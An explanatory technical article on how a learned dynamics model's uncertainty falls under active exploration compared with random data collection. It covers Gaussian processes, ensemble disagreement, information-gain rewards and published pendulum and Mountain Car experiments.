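# How uncertainty about a learned dynamics model falls under active exploration and under random data collection

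## What does it mean for a model to be uncertain about how a system behaves?

A dynamics model predicts a system's next state from its current state and the action applied to it. Controllers for robots, vehicles and simulated characters use such models to plan, by simulating different sequences of actions and choosing the one with the best predicted outcome before acting. An engineer can derive the model for a simple machine from physics, but friction, contact and wear make this hard for many other systems. The usual alternative is to record how the system behaves and fit a model to the recordings.

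A learned dynamics model may predict very well in situations that its training data cover and very badly elsewhere, and the prediction alone doesn't show which case applies. Many learned models therefore come with an uncertainty estimate, a number for every state and action that is large where the data don't determine the outcome and small where they do. The estimate falls as the learner gathers more data, and how fast it falls depends heavily on which data the learner gathers. Researchers most often compare acting at random with deliberately going where the estimate is large.

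### A pendulum and two ways to collect data

A rigid pendulum with a small motor at its pivot is a simple example of such a system. Its state x is its angle and angular velocity, and the action u is the torque the motor applies. Gymnasium, a public library of simulated control problems, has a standard version in which the angular velocity stays between −8 and 8 and the torque between −2 and 2. Each run starts at a random angle with an angular velocity between −1 and 1, and stops after 200 steps.

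Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, write a system of this kind as

x′ = f(x, u) + w

Here x′ is the state one step later, f is a fixed function that the learner does not know, and w is Gaussian noise with variance σ², independent from step to step. In *Actively Learning Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Buisson-Fenet, Solowjow and Trimpe (2019) instead assume that the pendulum follows f exactly and the learner measures its state with error. They treat the regression inputs as noise-free for simplicity, so the regression problem is the same.

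The learner collects data in episodes. At the start of each episode, it fixes a policy, a rule that maps the current state to an action. It runs the policy for T steps, adds the transitions to the dataset, and refits its model before the next episode. Under random collection, the policy draws a random torque at each step, regardless of what the model can already predict. Under active exploration, the learner uses one of several algorithms to choose a policy whose data it expects to reduce the model's uncertainty. The two methods can use the same model and number of steps, but they collect different pairs of state and action, written z = (x, u).

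### Ignorance and noise

Suppose the model predicts that a pendulum's angular velocity will be 3.0, but the sensor reads 3.4. The model may have f wrong near this state and torque because the dataset holds few transitions there. This is epistemic uncertainty. Chua et al. (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, attribute it to having too little data to determine the underlying system, and note that it should vanish in the limit of infinite data. Alternatively, the model may have f exactly right and the pendulum may have received a random kick. This is aleatoric noise. More data gives a better estimate of its size but does not remove it.

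Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, split the variance of a prediction along this line. Take M versions of the model that are all plausible given the data. Version m predicts a mean ŷₘ and a noise variance sₘ, and ȳ is the average of the means. Then, approximately,

total variance = average of (ŷₘ − ȳ)² + average of sₘ

The first term is the spread among the plausible versions, and it goes to zero once they agree. The second is the noise they predict on average.

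Confusing the two terms causes practical problems because noise can vary from place to place. If the pendulum's bearing rattles at high speed, predictions at high speed will always be poor. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an agent rewarded for prediction error may keep exploring such a region indefinitely. The standard example is the "noisy TV", a screen of random static whose next picture no model can predict.

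The line between epistemic uncertainty and irreducible noise also depends on the model's inputs. Khan and Šiljak (2026) make this point in *Nothing to Disagree About* for robot world models, which are dynamics models that work from camera images. A model that sees several past frames could in principle learn to identify a change in friction from the way a block moves, but no model can identify a shove that never shows up in its inputs, so the shove behaves like irreducible noise. Similarly, if someone swaps the pendulum's bob for a heavier one between episodes and the inputs are only angle, velocity and torque, the swaps look like noise, and no amount of such data reduces the uncertainty they cause. If the inputs also include the last few steps, the model can infer the weight, and the same variation becomes epistemic.

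### The Gaussian process

For one class of models the epistemic part has an exact formula. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before any data it assigns f(z) a mean, here zero, and a variance at every input z, and a function called the kernel, k(a, b), sets how closely the values of f at inputs a and b go together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ℓ²)

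which equals 1 when a and b coincide, 0.61 when they lie one length-scale ℓ apart, and 0.01 at three length-scales. A short ℓ means a function that can change quickly.

Now add n observations at inputs z₁ to zₙ, with the observed outputs in a vector y. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give the standard result. Writing vₙ for the model's variance, to keep it apart from the noise variance σ²:

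μₙ(z) = kₙ(z)ᵀ (Kₙ + σ²I)⁻¹ y

vₙ(z) = k(z, z) − kₙ(z)ᵀ (Kₙ + σ²I)⁻¹ kₙ(z)

The vector kₙ(z) lists the kernel values between z and each of the n inputs, the matrix Kₙ holds the kernel values among those inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The mean μₙ is the prediction. The variance vₙ is the epistemic uncertainty, which equals the variance before any data minus the part the data account for. Modeling the pendulum takes two such processes, one for the next angle and one for the next angular velocity.

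The observed outputs y appear only in the first formula. With a fixed kernel, a surprising observation and an expected one at the same input therefore reduce the variance by the same amount. In practice, people refit the length-scale to the data, as Buisson-Fenet and colleagues do, so the outputs do affect the variance indirectly. The variance is exact only for the kernel that the modeller assumed, and a bad choice of kernel is one way a model can be certain and wrong.

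### Information gain

Variance describes the model at one input. To put a single figure on how much a batch of data teaches about f as a whole, researchers use information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about f from seeing the observations. Srinivas and colleagues define it through entropy H, Shannon's measure of how spread out a distribution is:

I(y; f) = H(y) − H(y | f)

The first term is our uncertainty about the observations before we make them. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if we already knew f, which comes only from noise.

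For one observation the subtraction is short. A Gaussian with variance s has entropy ½ ln(2πe·s). Before the observation, the model's forecast of y at input z has variance v(z) + σ², because both its ignorance and the noise contribute. For someone who knows f, only σ² remains. The difference is

½ ln(1 + v(z)/σ²)

in units called nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. Only the ratio matters. With a model variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1 the observation is worth 1.20 nats. Raise the noise variance to 10 and the same ignorance yields 0.05 nats, so a place can be thoroughly unknown and still not worth a visit.

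Imagine putting the pendulum into exactly the same state, applying exactly the same torque, and recording one component of the next state, again and again. The prior variance is 1 and the noise variance 0.1. Every entry of Kₙ and kₙ(z) is then 1, and the variance formula collapses to

vₙ = 0.1 / (n + 0.1) = 1 / (1 + 10n)

| Observation number n | Model variance after it | Gain from it (nats) | Total gain so far (nats) |
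|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.32 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.19 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.052 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 3.45 |

The first observation removes nine tenths of the variance. After n observations, the variance is roughly 0.1/n. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it falls roughly as 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as much data. The forecast of the next reading improves far less because the reading itself is noisy. After ten observations, the forecast's variance is 0.11, of which 0.10 is noise.

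The same formula shows that repeated observations at one input reduce the variance little elsewhere in the state space. One length-scale away, the variance drops from 1 to 0.67 after the first observation and to 0.64 after the tenth, and it never falls below 0.63 however many more follow. Three length-scales away, it barely moves from 1. Ten observations at one input yield 2.31 nats of information in total, while ten at inputs too far apart to inform one another yield 1.20 each, or 12.0 in total, and this difference is the reason for choosing where to collect data.

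Between those two extremes the gains still add up, provided the variance is updated after every observation. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the total for a sequence is the sum of ½ ln(1 + v/σ²) over its points, where v is the variance at each point just before it is observed. Sukhija and colleagues apply this expression to a whole episode, also summing over the components of the state, but they hold the variances at their values from before the episode. Their sum is therefore an upper bound on the information in the episode. Data from the fifth step, for example, already reduce uncertainty about the sixth, and the sum counts that shared information twice.

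### Ensemble disagreement

Gaussian processes suit small, smooth problems. Chua and colleagues point out that Gaussian processes scale poorly with the number of dimensions, and that their usual kernels fit badly where the dynamics change abruptly, such as when a robot's foot or gripper makes contact. Neural networks can handle both problems, but a single trained network gives only one function, with no indication of which other functions would have fit the data equally well.

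The common remedy is to train several networks and compare them. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, use five. Each starts from different random weights and trains on its own resample of the data, drawn with replacement so that some transitions appear twice and others not at all. Their estimate of uncertainty at (x, u) is the variance of the members' predictions,

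d(x, u) = average over members of ‖fᵢ(x, u) − f̄(x, u)‖²

where fᵢ is the prediction of member i and f̄ is the mean prediction. If five members predict next angular velocities of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, the disagreement is 0.004. If they predict 0.5, 1.5, 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0, it is 1.46. Computing it requires no observation of the actual next state, so a planner can evaluate it for places that the pendulum has not visited.

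Disagreement among an ensemble's members can estimate uncertainty because their predictions are similar where there are many transitions for every member to fit, and differ where there are none and the predictions depend on random starting weights and resampling. Pathak and colleagues argue that disagreement also falls where outcomes are noisy. With enough samples, every member learns the mean outcome, so the members agree even though each prediction still misses by the size of the noise.

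Ensemble members can also output a noise variance along with a mean, as those of Chua and colleagues do. The variance estimates aleatoric noise and can't replace disagreement between members. Chua and colleagues caution that it takes arbitrary values far from the data. Caron and colleagues relate disagreement to information gain for ensembles of this kind. They subtract the average entropy of the members' separate predictions from the entropy of their averaged prediction. The noise that all members share cancels out, and the difference is the expected information gain about the dynamics.

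An ensemble's spread has a weaker justification as a measure of uncertainty than a Gaussian process's variance. The variance follows from assumptions the modeller has written down, whereas the spread comes from random weights and random resampling, and nothing fixes its scale. *Biased Dreams* (2026) adds that agreement between the networks can be read as accuracy only if they have enough capacity to represent the true dynamics. Networks that all fail to capture the same part of the dynamics can agree on a wrong prediction.

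### Data come from trajectories

In the repeated-observation example, someone put the pendulum into the same state over and over. Much of the theory of choosing data assumes that kind of freedom. Buisson-Fenet and colleagues take sensor placement as the standard case, where the learner can measure at any of a set of possible locations, immediately and in any order.

A learner cannot set a physical pendulum directly to the state it wants to measure. To find out what full torque does as the pendulum passes the top at speed 6, it must first get the pendulum to the top at that speed. The same is true of a car. In *Gaussian-Process-based Adaptive Tracking Control with Dynamic Active Learning for Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (2025), the model's inputs are the vehicle's own velocities, so measuring at a given combination of velocities requires driving the vehicle until it reaches them. A simulator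 may let its user set the state directly, and some methods rely on that, but Sukhija and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic for most real systems, where one can only run a policy and record what follows.

This constraint makes the problem circular. According to Reichel and Hirche (2026) in *Active Learning of Flows from Curve Observations using Gaussian Processes*, the basic difficulty of the field is that the learner has to plan trajectories without a model, but to get a model it has to steer into the regions where its uncertainty is high. A plan based on the current estimate of f may miss its target, especially where the estimate is worst. Even a successful plan takes steps to get there, and much of the data from those steps comes from states that earlier episodes have already crossed. When every episode begins with the pendulum hanging at rest, the learner can't avoid repeating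 measurements near the bottom of the swing, as in the table above.

Some states lie out of reach altogether, and asking for low uncertainty there makes no sense. Sukhija and colleagues therefore define the reachable set

R = { z : some allowed policy π and some step t ≤ T give p(z at step t | π, f) > 0 }

that is, all pairs of state and action that at least one allowed policy can produce within an episode. It depends on the starting state, the length T, the limits on the action and the true f, so the learner does not know it in advance. Gymnasium's random starts put every angle in the set from the first step, at least at low speed. A pendulum that always starts hanging is different. Its motor is too weak to lift it in one push and has to pump it back and forth, so a very short episode reaches only a patch around the bottom. One wrinkle: Gaussian noise gives every state some positive probability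 density, so under that noise the definition, read literally, lets in nearly everything. The sensible reading is the set that policies can reach without a freak run of noise.

There are two common ways to summarize the uncertainties over this set in one number. Reichel and Hirche integrate the variance over the state space, which amounts to an average. Sukhija and colleagues, for their pendulum, draw transitions at random from the reachable set and report the largest uncertainty among them. The two measures can differ greatly for the same model. If 990 of a thousand reachable pairs have variance 0.01 and the other ten have variance 1, the average is about 0.02, which suggests that learning is nearly complete, but the maximum is still 1, the value before any data was collected.

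The maximum uncertainty over a set of sampled points can miss a small region of high uncertainty if none of the points fall in it. The average uncertainty depends on how the points are weighted. If each state-action pair is weighted by how often the data-collecting policy visits it, the average will be low for almost any policy, because those are the places where the data are. Lowering the maximum and lowering the average also call for different data. With a squared exponential kernel, the most uncertain point tends to be on the edge of the region, as Reichel and Hirche note. A measurement there reduces uncertainty at fewer neighbouring points than one in the interior, so repeatedly measuring at the most uncertain point can be a slow way to lower the average.

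## How does an exploring agent choose where to collect data?

An exploring agent needs a way to score each trajectory it could follow, and a way to find a high-scoring one while its model is still poor. OPAX (Optimistic Active eXploration), an algorithm by Sukhija and colleagues, specifies both. It explores without a task, aiming for a model that is accurate across the reachable set, so that a planner can use the model for tasks specified later. An algorithm that learns a model to solve one task collects data mostly where that task's reward is high, and its model predicts poorly elsewhere.

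### Scoring an episode by its information

Ideally the agent would choose the policies for all N episodes together, to maximize the total information gain about f. Sukhija and colleagues point out that this is a hard planning problem even when the dynamics are known. OPAX therefore chooses one episode at a time. Before episode n it looks for the policy

πₙ = argmax over π of E[ I(f ; y along τ | data from episodes 1 to n−1) ]

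where τ is the trajectory that π produces, y stands for the observations along it, and the expectation runs over the noise.

Even for a single episode this quantity is awkward to compute. With a Gaussian process and one state component it equals ½ ln det(I + Σ/σ²), where Σ is the T × T matrix of covariances between the values of f at the T visited inputs. Every step interacts with every other step, so a planner can't add up a score as it goes along. A lemma in the OPAX paper replaces the determinant with the upper bound introduced earlier:

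I ≤ ½ Σₜ Σⱼ ln(1 + vⱼ(zₜ)/σ²)

Here vⱼ(zₜ) is the model's variance for state component j at the input visited at step t, given the data from before the episode.

In H(y) − H(y | f), the second term is the entropy of the noise alone. To bound H(y), the proof uses the fact that a Gaussian has the largest entropy of all distributions with the same covariance. Substituting a Gaussian gives the determinant above as an upper bound. By Hadamard's inequality, the determinant of a covariance matrix is at most the product of its diagonal entries, which here are 1 + v/σ². The logarithm turns this product into a sum.

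For a Gaussian process, the Gaussian substitution is exact. The double counting comes from Hadamard's inequality, which drops the off-diagonal entries, and it can be large. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, as in the earlier table, an episode that spent all 200 steps at one unfamiliar input would score 200 × 1.20 = 240 nats, but its true information gain would be 3.8 nats. An episode that visited 200 inputs too far apart to inform one another would also score 240 nats, and its true information gain would be 240 nats. The sum therefore rewards reaching unfamiliar inputs but does not penalize revisiting them within an episode. Sukhija and colleagues justify using it because information gain lies between zero and the sum, so it must go to zero if the sum does.

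Each step now has its own reward, ln(1 + v/σ²) summed over the state components, so finding a policy becomes an ordinary optimal control problem. Before each episode, OPAX solves this problem with the current model. It then runs the resulting policy and refits the model to all the data so far.

For the pendulum, the ensemble version uses seven networks and episodes of 200 steps. To plan, an optimizer samples 500 candidate action sequences for the next 20 steps, shifts its sampling towards the best 50, and repeats this ten times. The theory describes a policy planned for the whole episode, while the implementation plans 20 steps ahead and replans as it goes.

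### Planning with a model that is still wrong

To score a policy, the planner has to predict which inputs the policy will visit, using the model that the data are meant to improve. This is the circular problem described earlier. Small errors also build up, because a wrong prediction at one step makes the next prediction start from the wrong state. Sukhija and colleagues compare three ways to plan under these conditions.

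The simplest approach is to plan as if the mean prediction μ were the truth, as Buisson-Fenet and colleagues do. The planner then looks for states where the model is uncertain, but ignores uncertainty about whether its actions will lead there. If μ wrongly implies that an unfamiliar region is out of reach, the planner won't try to go there, and the agent may never collect the data that would correct μ. Sukhija and colleagues note that this approach has been proven optimal only for linear systems.

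A planner can instead sample from the plausible models. In one scheme, taken from Chua and colleagues, the planner simulates several trajectories, draws a random ensemble member to predict each next state, and averages the trajectories' scores. MAX, the algorithm in *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018), also draws a new member at each simulated step.

OPAX uses an optimistic planner, which it adopts from earlier work by Curi and colleagues. The planner simulates

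x̂ₜ₊₁ = μ(x̂ₜ, uₜ) + β s(x̂ₜ, uₜ) ηₜ + wₜ

where s is the model's standard deviation, the square root of v, and β sets the width of the confidence band. The vector η has one entry per state component, each between −1 and 1, and the planner chooses η along with the policy. In effect it may pick any transition inside the band, and it picks those that lead to the most reward. Suppose the model is calibrated, so that with high probability the true f stays inside the band everywhere. Then some choice of η reproduces f exactly, and the best optimistic score is at least as high as the score of the best policy under the true dynamics.

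A hypothetical example shows how the planners differ. The pendulum hangs at rest, and the agent has no data for speeds above 2.5. The model predicts that full torque will add 0.20 to the speed at each of the next ten steps, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

- The mean planner predicts a final speed of 2.0 and finds nothing new to learn from the push.
- The sampling planner draws a new error at each step, and these errors mostly cancel. The final speed has a standard deviation of only 0.16, and it passes 2.5 in fewer than one simulated run in a thousand.
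- The optimistic planner, with β = 2, may assume a gain of 0.30 at every step. It predicts a speed of 3.0 and tries the push.

Independent errors at each step misrepresent the uncertainty here, because the true f is a single fixed function. If the motor is stronger than predicted at one speed, it is probably stronger than predicted at the next speed too. A planner that drew one model and kept it for all ten steps would pass 2.5 in about 16% of its runs.

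The optimistic plan fails if the true gain is 0.20 per step, because the pendulum then never gets near the unfamiliar speeds. The OPAX analysis shows that the optimistic next state differs from the real one by at most (1 + √d) β ‖s‖ at each step, where d is the number of state components. A plan can therefore be far off only if it passes through inputs where the model is uncertain, and the data from those inputs shrink the band that allowed the plan.

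Each state component adds a control for the planner to choose, which makes planning harder. One test in the OPAX paper uses a simulated robot arm with four blocks, whose state has 58 numbers and whose action has four, so full optimism would require optimizing 62 controls at every step. For this system, Sukhija and colleagues drop η and let the planner choose which of five ensemble members predicts each next state. This limits its optimism to transitions that at least one member predicts.

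The width of the band, set by β, is another weak point. For Gaussian processes, theory supplies a β that makes the band valid. In the experiments, β is a constant chosen by hand, 2 for the pendulum and 1 for a car that has to climb out of a valley, and nothing guarantees that a neural ensemble's band contains the truth. On the pendulum, results from the three planners differed much less from each other than from those of random collection.

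### Rewards based on disagreement

An agent can use the variance of an ensemble's predictions as its reward, without the logarithm or the noise term. Pathak and colleagues do this with the disagreement d(x, u) defined earlier. Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020) applies the same idea to a world model learned from camera images and trains the exploration policy inside that model. According to Sukhija and colleagues, the Plan2Explore paper also includes an argument linking the disagreement reward to information gain.

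MAX compares the ensemble members' whole predicted distributions, including the noise each member predicts. Its reward is their Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much several distributions differ. Caron and colleagues equate this divergence with the expected information gain.

Let θ stand for the unknown parameters of the dynamics, and p(θ) for the current distribution over them given the data. Observing a next state s′ turns p(θ) into p(θ | s′). Averaged over the next states that the current model predicts, the expected information gain is

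EIG = E[ ln p(θ | s′) − ln p(θ) ]

In this form it is nearly useless for planning, because it calls for a refitted model for every next state that might occur. Bayes' rule removes the problem. It says that p(θ | s′)/p(θ) = p(s′ | θ)/p(s′), so

EIG = E[ ln p(s′ | θ) − ln p(s′) ]

Only predictions of the next state are left. Entropy is the average of −ln p, which gives

EIG = H[p(s′)] − average over θ of H[p(s′ | θ)]

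An ensemble stands in for the distribution over θ with M members of equal weight, and p(s′) becomes the average of their predicted distributions p₁ to p_M:

EIG = H[ (1/M) Σ pₘ ] − (1/M) Σ H[pₘ]

The entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies is the definition of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Suppose two ensemble members predict whether a pendulum near the top will fall left or right. If both give each side a probability of one half, so does their average. The average and each member then have entropy ln 2, and the reward, which is the difference, is zero because watching the fall can't favour either member. If one member is certain of left and the other of right, the average still has entropy ln 2, but each member has entropy zero. The reward is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because one observation shows which member is right.

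The equality is exact when one of the M members is the true model, so the reward measures information about which member that is. The reward therefore can't exceed ln M (1.61 nats for five members), however far apart the predictions are, whereas the reward from a Gaussian process has no such limit.

Continuous states bring another difficulty, because the average of several Gaussians has no closed-form entropy. Shyam and colleagues replace Shannon's entropy with the quadratic Rényi entropy, −ln ∫ p(s′)² ds′, which does have one. For two members that predict means a distance Δ apart with the same noise variance σ², their reward simplifies to

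−ln[ (1 + exp(−Δ²/4σ²)) / 2 ]

The table compares this with the other rewards for a single state component. The OPAX column uses the variance of the two means as v and keeps the factor ½.

| Means predicted by the two members | Noise variance | Disagreement | OPAX | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 2.0 and 3.0 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 0.0 and 6.0 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 2.26 | 0.69 |
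| 2.0 and 2.0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OPAX and MAX give nearly the same scores when the ensemble members' predictions are close together. Both give less weight to disagreement that would be slow to resolve because of heavy noise, while a plain disagreement score does not. The two methods differ when the predictions are far apart and MAX's score reaches its maximum of ln 2.

In practice MAX discounts noise less than the table suggests. Shyam and colleagues worry that in a nearly noiseless system the agent would waste effort on matching tiny predicted variances, so they move each predicted variance towards a fixed upper bound. A setting λ controls how far, from 0 (use only the bound) to 1 (use only the prediction). All their continuous experiments use λ = 0.1, which makes the noise term close to constant, so the reward depends mainly on the spread of the predicted means.

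The logarithm also affects which trajectory scores higher. With a noise variance of 0.1, one ten-step trajectory might visit one input with variance 1 and nine with variance 0.01, while another visits ten inputs with variance 0.1. The sum of variances is higher for the first trajectory (1.09 against 1.00), but the sum of ½ ln(1 + v/σ²) is higher for the second (3.5 against 1.6). Sukhija and colleagues prove that each reward bounds the other up to a constant factor, and OPAX did about as well when they ran it with plain variances. They prefer the logarithmic form because it extends naturally to noise that varies between inputs.

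### Why prediction error gets stuck on noise

A simpler way to reward exploration, and an older one, is to pay the agent for being surprised. The reward is the distance between the predicted and the observed next state. Its expected square, for one state component, splits into two parts:

E[(s′ − f̂)²] = (f − f̂)² + σ²

where f̂ is the prediction. More data drives the squared model error (f − f̂)² to zero, but it leaves σ² where it was.

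If an agent's reward is its squared prediction error, noise in the dynamics adds to the reward, and the harm this does depends on how the noise is distributed. Suppose the noise variance is 0.1 everywhere. The expected reward is then 0.1 in a region the model has learned perfectly and 0.6 in a region where the squared model error is 0.5. The agent correctly goes to the second region, although the reward never falls to zero to mark the end of exploration. If the noise variance in the learned region is instead 1.0, the expected reward there stays at 1.0 however much data the agent collects, while the expected reward in the other region is still 0.6. The agent then keeps returning to the region where it has nothing left to learn.

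Caron and colleagues test two versions of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The noise is constant in one version and larger at high speed and near the valley floor in the other. The car moves at random while an ensemble learns the dynamics. After every 64 steps, the researchers record the prediction error, the entropy of the predicted next state, and the expected information gain. The information gain falls towards zero along nearly the same path in both versions, while the error and the entropy level off well above it.

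Entropy is also consistently higher when the noise varies. The experiment shows that prediction error persists, but it gives only weak evidence that varying noise increases the error, because the curves for the two versions separate only slightly over the first 50 or so updates and then settle at similar values. When the ensemble planned exploration with each reward, the information-gain agent reached the goal within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs with varying noise, and the entropy agent did so in 8 of 20.

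Noise can also distort disagreement rewards, at least early on. Shyam and colleagues made the leftmost state in a simulated chain random. Whatever the agent does there, it is equally likely to stay put or move one state to the right. The networks had been trained on only a few of these outcomes, so their predicted probabilities differed. This disagreement arose next to where the agent started and outweighed the smaller uncertainty about the far end. MAX still explored the chain, but more slowly.

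After n visits to an input with noise variance σ², the ensemble members' estimates of the mean have a variance of roughly σ²/n. With a noise variance of 1 and ten visits, plain disagreement therefore still gives a reward of about 0.1. OPAX's reward, which divides by the noise variance, is about 0.05 nats. This division only helps if the agent has a decent estimate of the noise, which it may not have early in exploration.

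Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, object to such methods on these grounds: they do escape the noise eventually, but only after spending many samples on it. Their remedy, Learning Progress Monitoring, rewards the agent for improvements in its predictions. One network predicts the next observation, and its log error is ε = ln(mean squared error). A second network learns to predict what the log error was for a given observation and action before the latest update of the first. The reward is

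r = (log error expected from the previous model) − (log error of the current model)

In a region of pure noise, an update changes nothing and the average reward is zero. Where an update halves the error, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69. The second network is necessary because the reward must be calculated against an average. Hou and colleagues show that comparing with a single earlier model can produce a negative reward for informative data.

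They also prove that, if the noise is Gaussian and some further assumptions about the likelihood hold, the reward is at least a constant times the information gain, and one is zero exactly when the other is. They call this a monotone relationship, but the theorem doesn't prove that, because it still allows a less informative transition to earn a higher reward than a more informative one.

The reward also suits images better than small states. The squared error of a 160 × 120 camera frame in three colours is an average over 57,600 numbers, so independent pixel noise nearly cancels out. A pendulum's state has only two numbers, and noise alone gives the log error of a single reading a standard deviation of about 1.3. That is nearly twice the reward for halving the error, so an agent would need many visits to detect its progress.

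### How far ahead to look

The learning-progress reward is also limited because the agent can compute it only after seeing the next observation, so a planner can't evaluate it for places the agent has not been. Shyam and colleagues call this kind of exploration reactive: the agent finds something new by chance, receives a bonus, and learns to return. By then the novelty may be gone, and the policy has to unlearn the behavior. Disagreement and expected information gain don't require the next observation, so an agent can use them to plan a path to somewhere new. MAX trains its exploration policy from scratch every 25 steps in the continuous experiments to avoid carrying over old behavior.

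Caron and colleagues tested two ways of using an information-gain bonus on Mountain Car. With constant noise, an agent that received the bonus only after acting did no better than a random agent at reaching the goal within 1,000 steps. An agent with the same bonus that simulated 100 steps ahead usually reached the goal.

An exploring agent needs to look more than one step ahead. Sukhija and colleagues mention a 2018 method by Jain and colleagues that picks the action with the largest information gain on the next transition. This can fail on a pendulum. Suppose the noise variance is 0.1 and the agent can reach high speeds, where the model's variance is 1, by pumping for 15 steps through familiar states with variance 0.01. It can also stay near the bottom and try slightly unusual torques with variance 0.02. On the next step, pumping yields 0.05 nats and staying yields 0.09, so the greedy agent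 stays, and it faces much the same choice one step later. Over 20 steps, pumping yields 6.7 nats and staying yields 1.8.

A longer horizon helps only if the simulation runs until the reward for pumping arrives. Ten steps would be too short, so the agent would still choose to stay. The 20-step horizon that OPAX uses on the pendulum therefore affects which parts of the state space the agent aims for.

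Even an agent that plans a full trajectory can plan a poor one, because the variances don't change during the simulation. Shyam and colleagues saw MAX make plans that looped between a pair of uncertain states instead of visiting many of them. Every pass earned the full reward in the plan, although in reality the first pass would have left little reward for later ones. The sum in the OPAX objective has the same flaw.

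With a Gaussian process, a planner could update the variance after each simulated step, because the variance does not depend on the observed values when the kernel is fixed. This would take a lot of computation. With the pendulum settings, one round of planning already simulates 500 sequences of 20 steps ten times, or 100,000 steps, and each step would need its own update. An ensemble has no equivalent update, because its spread changes only when the networks train again, and they would have to train on outcomes that have not happened yet.

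## How much faster did uncertainty fall in direct comparisons with random data?

Most experiments on active exploration report how well an agent performs a task or how much of a maze it covers. In one experiment, Sukhija and colleagues tracked the uncertainty itself and found that it fell more slowly under random collection. They plot the result but don't state a speed-up factor. The numbers in other studies describe prediction error, coverage or task success, and random collection's results range from nearly matching active exploration to failing completely.

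### Uncertainty on the pendulum

The researchers use Gymnasium's pendulum and plot the measure described earlier, the largest uncertainty among transitions sampled from the reachable set, against the number of episodes. They compare random torques with exploration for information using the mean, sampling and optimistic planners. They run all four strategies with Gaussian processes, in episodes of 100 steps, and again with the seven-network ensemble. Each curve averages ten runs with different random seeds.

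Random collection lowered the maximum more slowly with both kinds of model. All three planners did well with Gaussian processes. With ensembles, the optimistic planner reached slightly lower values than the other two, and slightly sooner. Sukhija and colleagues believe its extra exploration explains the difference, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

The lag's apparent size depends partly on the use of maximum uncertainty, which stays high if random torques seldom visit even one corner of the reachable set. An average over the same points would probably show a smaller lag.

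The plotted quantity is also the model's estimate of its uncertainty, not its error. The planners choose data to lower that estimate and random collection does not, so part of planning's advantage comes from the choice of measure. Planning could still have done worse, because each planner starts with a poor model and has to get the pendulum to the uncertain states. The experiment shows that a poor model is good enough for this on a system with two state variables.

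The Gaussian process curves mostly show how well each strategy covered the reachable set, because the measured values affect the variance only when someone refits the kernel. A model that predicts the next state poorly could produce a similar curve.

### Success on later tasks

Planning a task with the learned model tests its accuracy indirectly, because a plan fails if the model's predictions are wrong enough. Sukhija and colleagues set eight tasks on five simulated systems: the pendulum, MountainCar, a two-joint arm that has to touch a target, a jointed swimmer, and a two-legged runner called Cheetah. The agent explores without any task reward. Every few episodes, the researchers plan each task with the current mean prediction and record the score. The agent does not learn from these attempts. They report each method's best score across all episodes, which favors erratic methods because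 a single lucky evaluation can set the reported score.

Models trained on data from active exploration did considerably better than models trained on random data. The difference was clearest in MountainCar, where the reward is 100 for reaching the goal and otherwise only a small penalty for effort. No model trained on random data could solve it. The sampling planner did slightly worse there than the other two planners.

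The researchers also trained H-UCRL, an algorithm by Curi and colleagues that uses the same optimistic planner but optimizes for a task's reward instead of information. OPAX matched H-UCRL on the tasks H-UCRL had trained on, even though OPAX had explored without knowing those tasks. All the active exploration methods beat H-UCRL by a large margin on three tasks that were new to it, such as making Cheetah run backward after H-UCRL had trained on running forward.

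The largest system is the robot arm with four blocks and a 58-number state, simulated without noise. After each round of exploration, which adds 20 episodes of 100 steps, the researchers retrain the networks and measure how often a planner succeeds at placing, throwing and flipping blocks. On all three tasks, OPAX did at least as well as the best of the other methods, which included CEE-US, an earlier algorithm for exploring with a learned model. They ran each method only three times, too few to distinguish methods with similar success rates. They plot the success rates but don't give a number for how far random collection fell short.

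These experiments measure task success, and the pendulum is the only system that also has uncertainty measurements. For the other systems, the link between lower uncertainty and better plans is an inference.

### How much of the state space the agent reached

Caron and colleagues measured a similar failure in their noisy version of Mountain Car. A random agent covered under 40% of the state space in 1,000 steps, under 70% in 5,000 and about 90% in 10,000, but never reached the goal, which lay in the part it had missed. The agent that planned for information gain reached the goal within 1,000 steps in 17 of 20 runs with constant noise and 18 of 20 with varying noise.

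The information-gain curves from the same study come only from a random policy, so they can't show how much faster the gain falls under planning. They approach zero even though the random agent had great trouble getting out of the valley. A random policy eventually learns most of what it can in the places it visits, so the information gain there can be close to zero while the top of the hill remains unseen.

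In another experiment, the agent starts near the left end of a chain of 50 states and finds a sizeable reward only at the right end. Caron and colleagues tested their planner with three kinds of model: Gaussian processes, deep kernels (Gaussian processes that take their inputs from a neural network) and ensembles. With all three, it explored more effectively than agents that received a novelty bonus only after acting. The two kinds of Gaussian process did only marginally better than the ensemble, which suggests that an ensemble's rougher uncertainty estimate is good enough to guide exploration, at least on a small problem.

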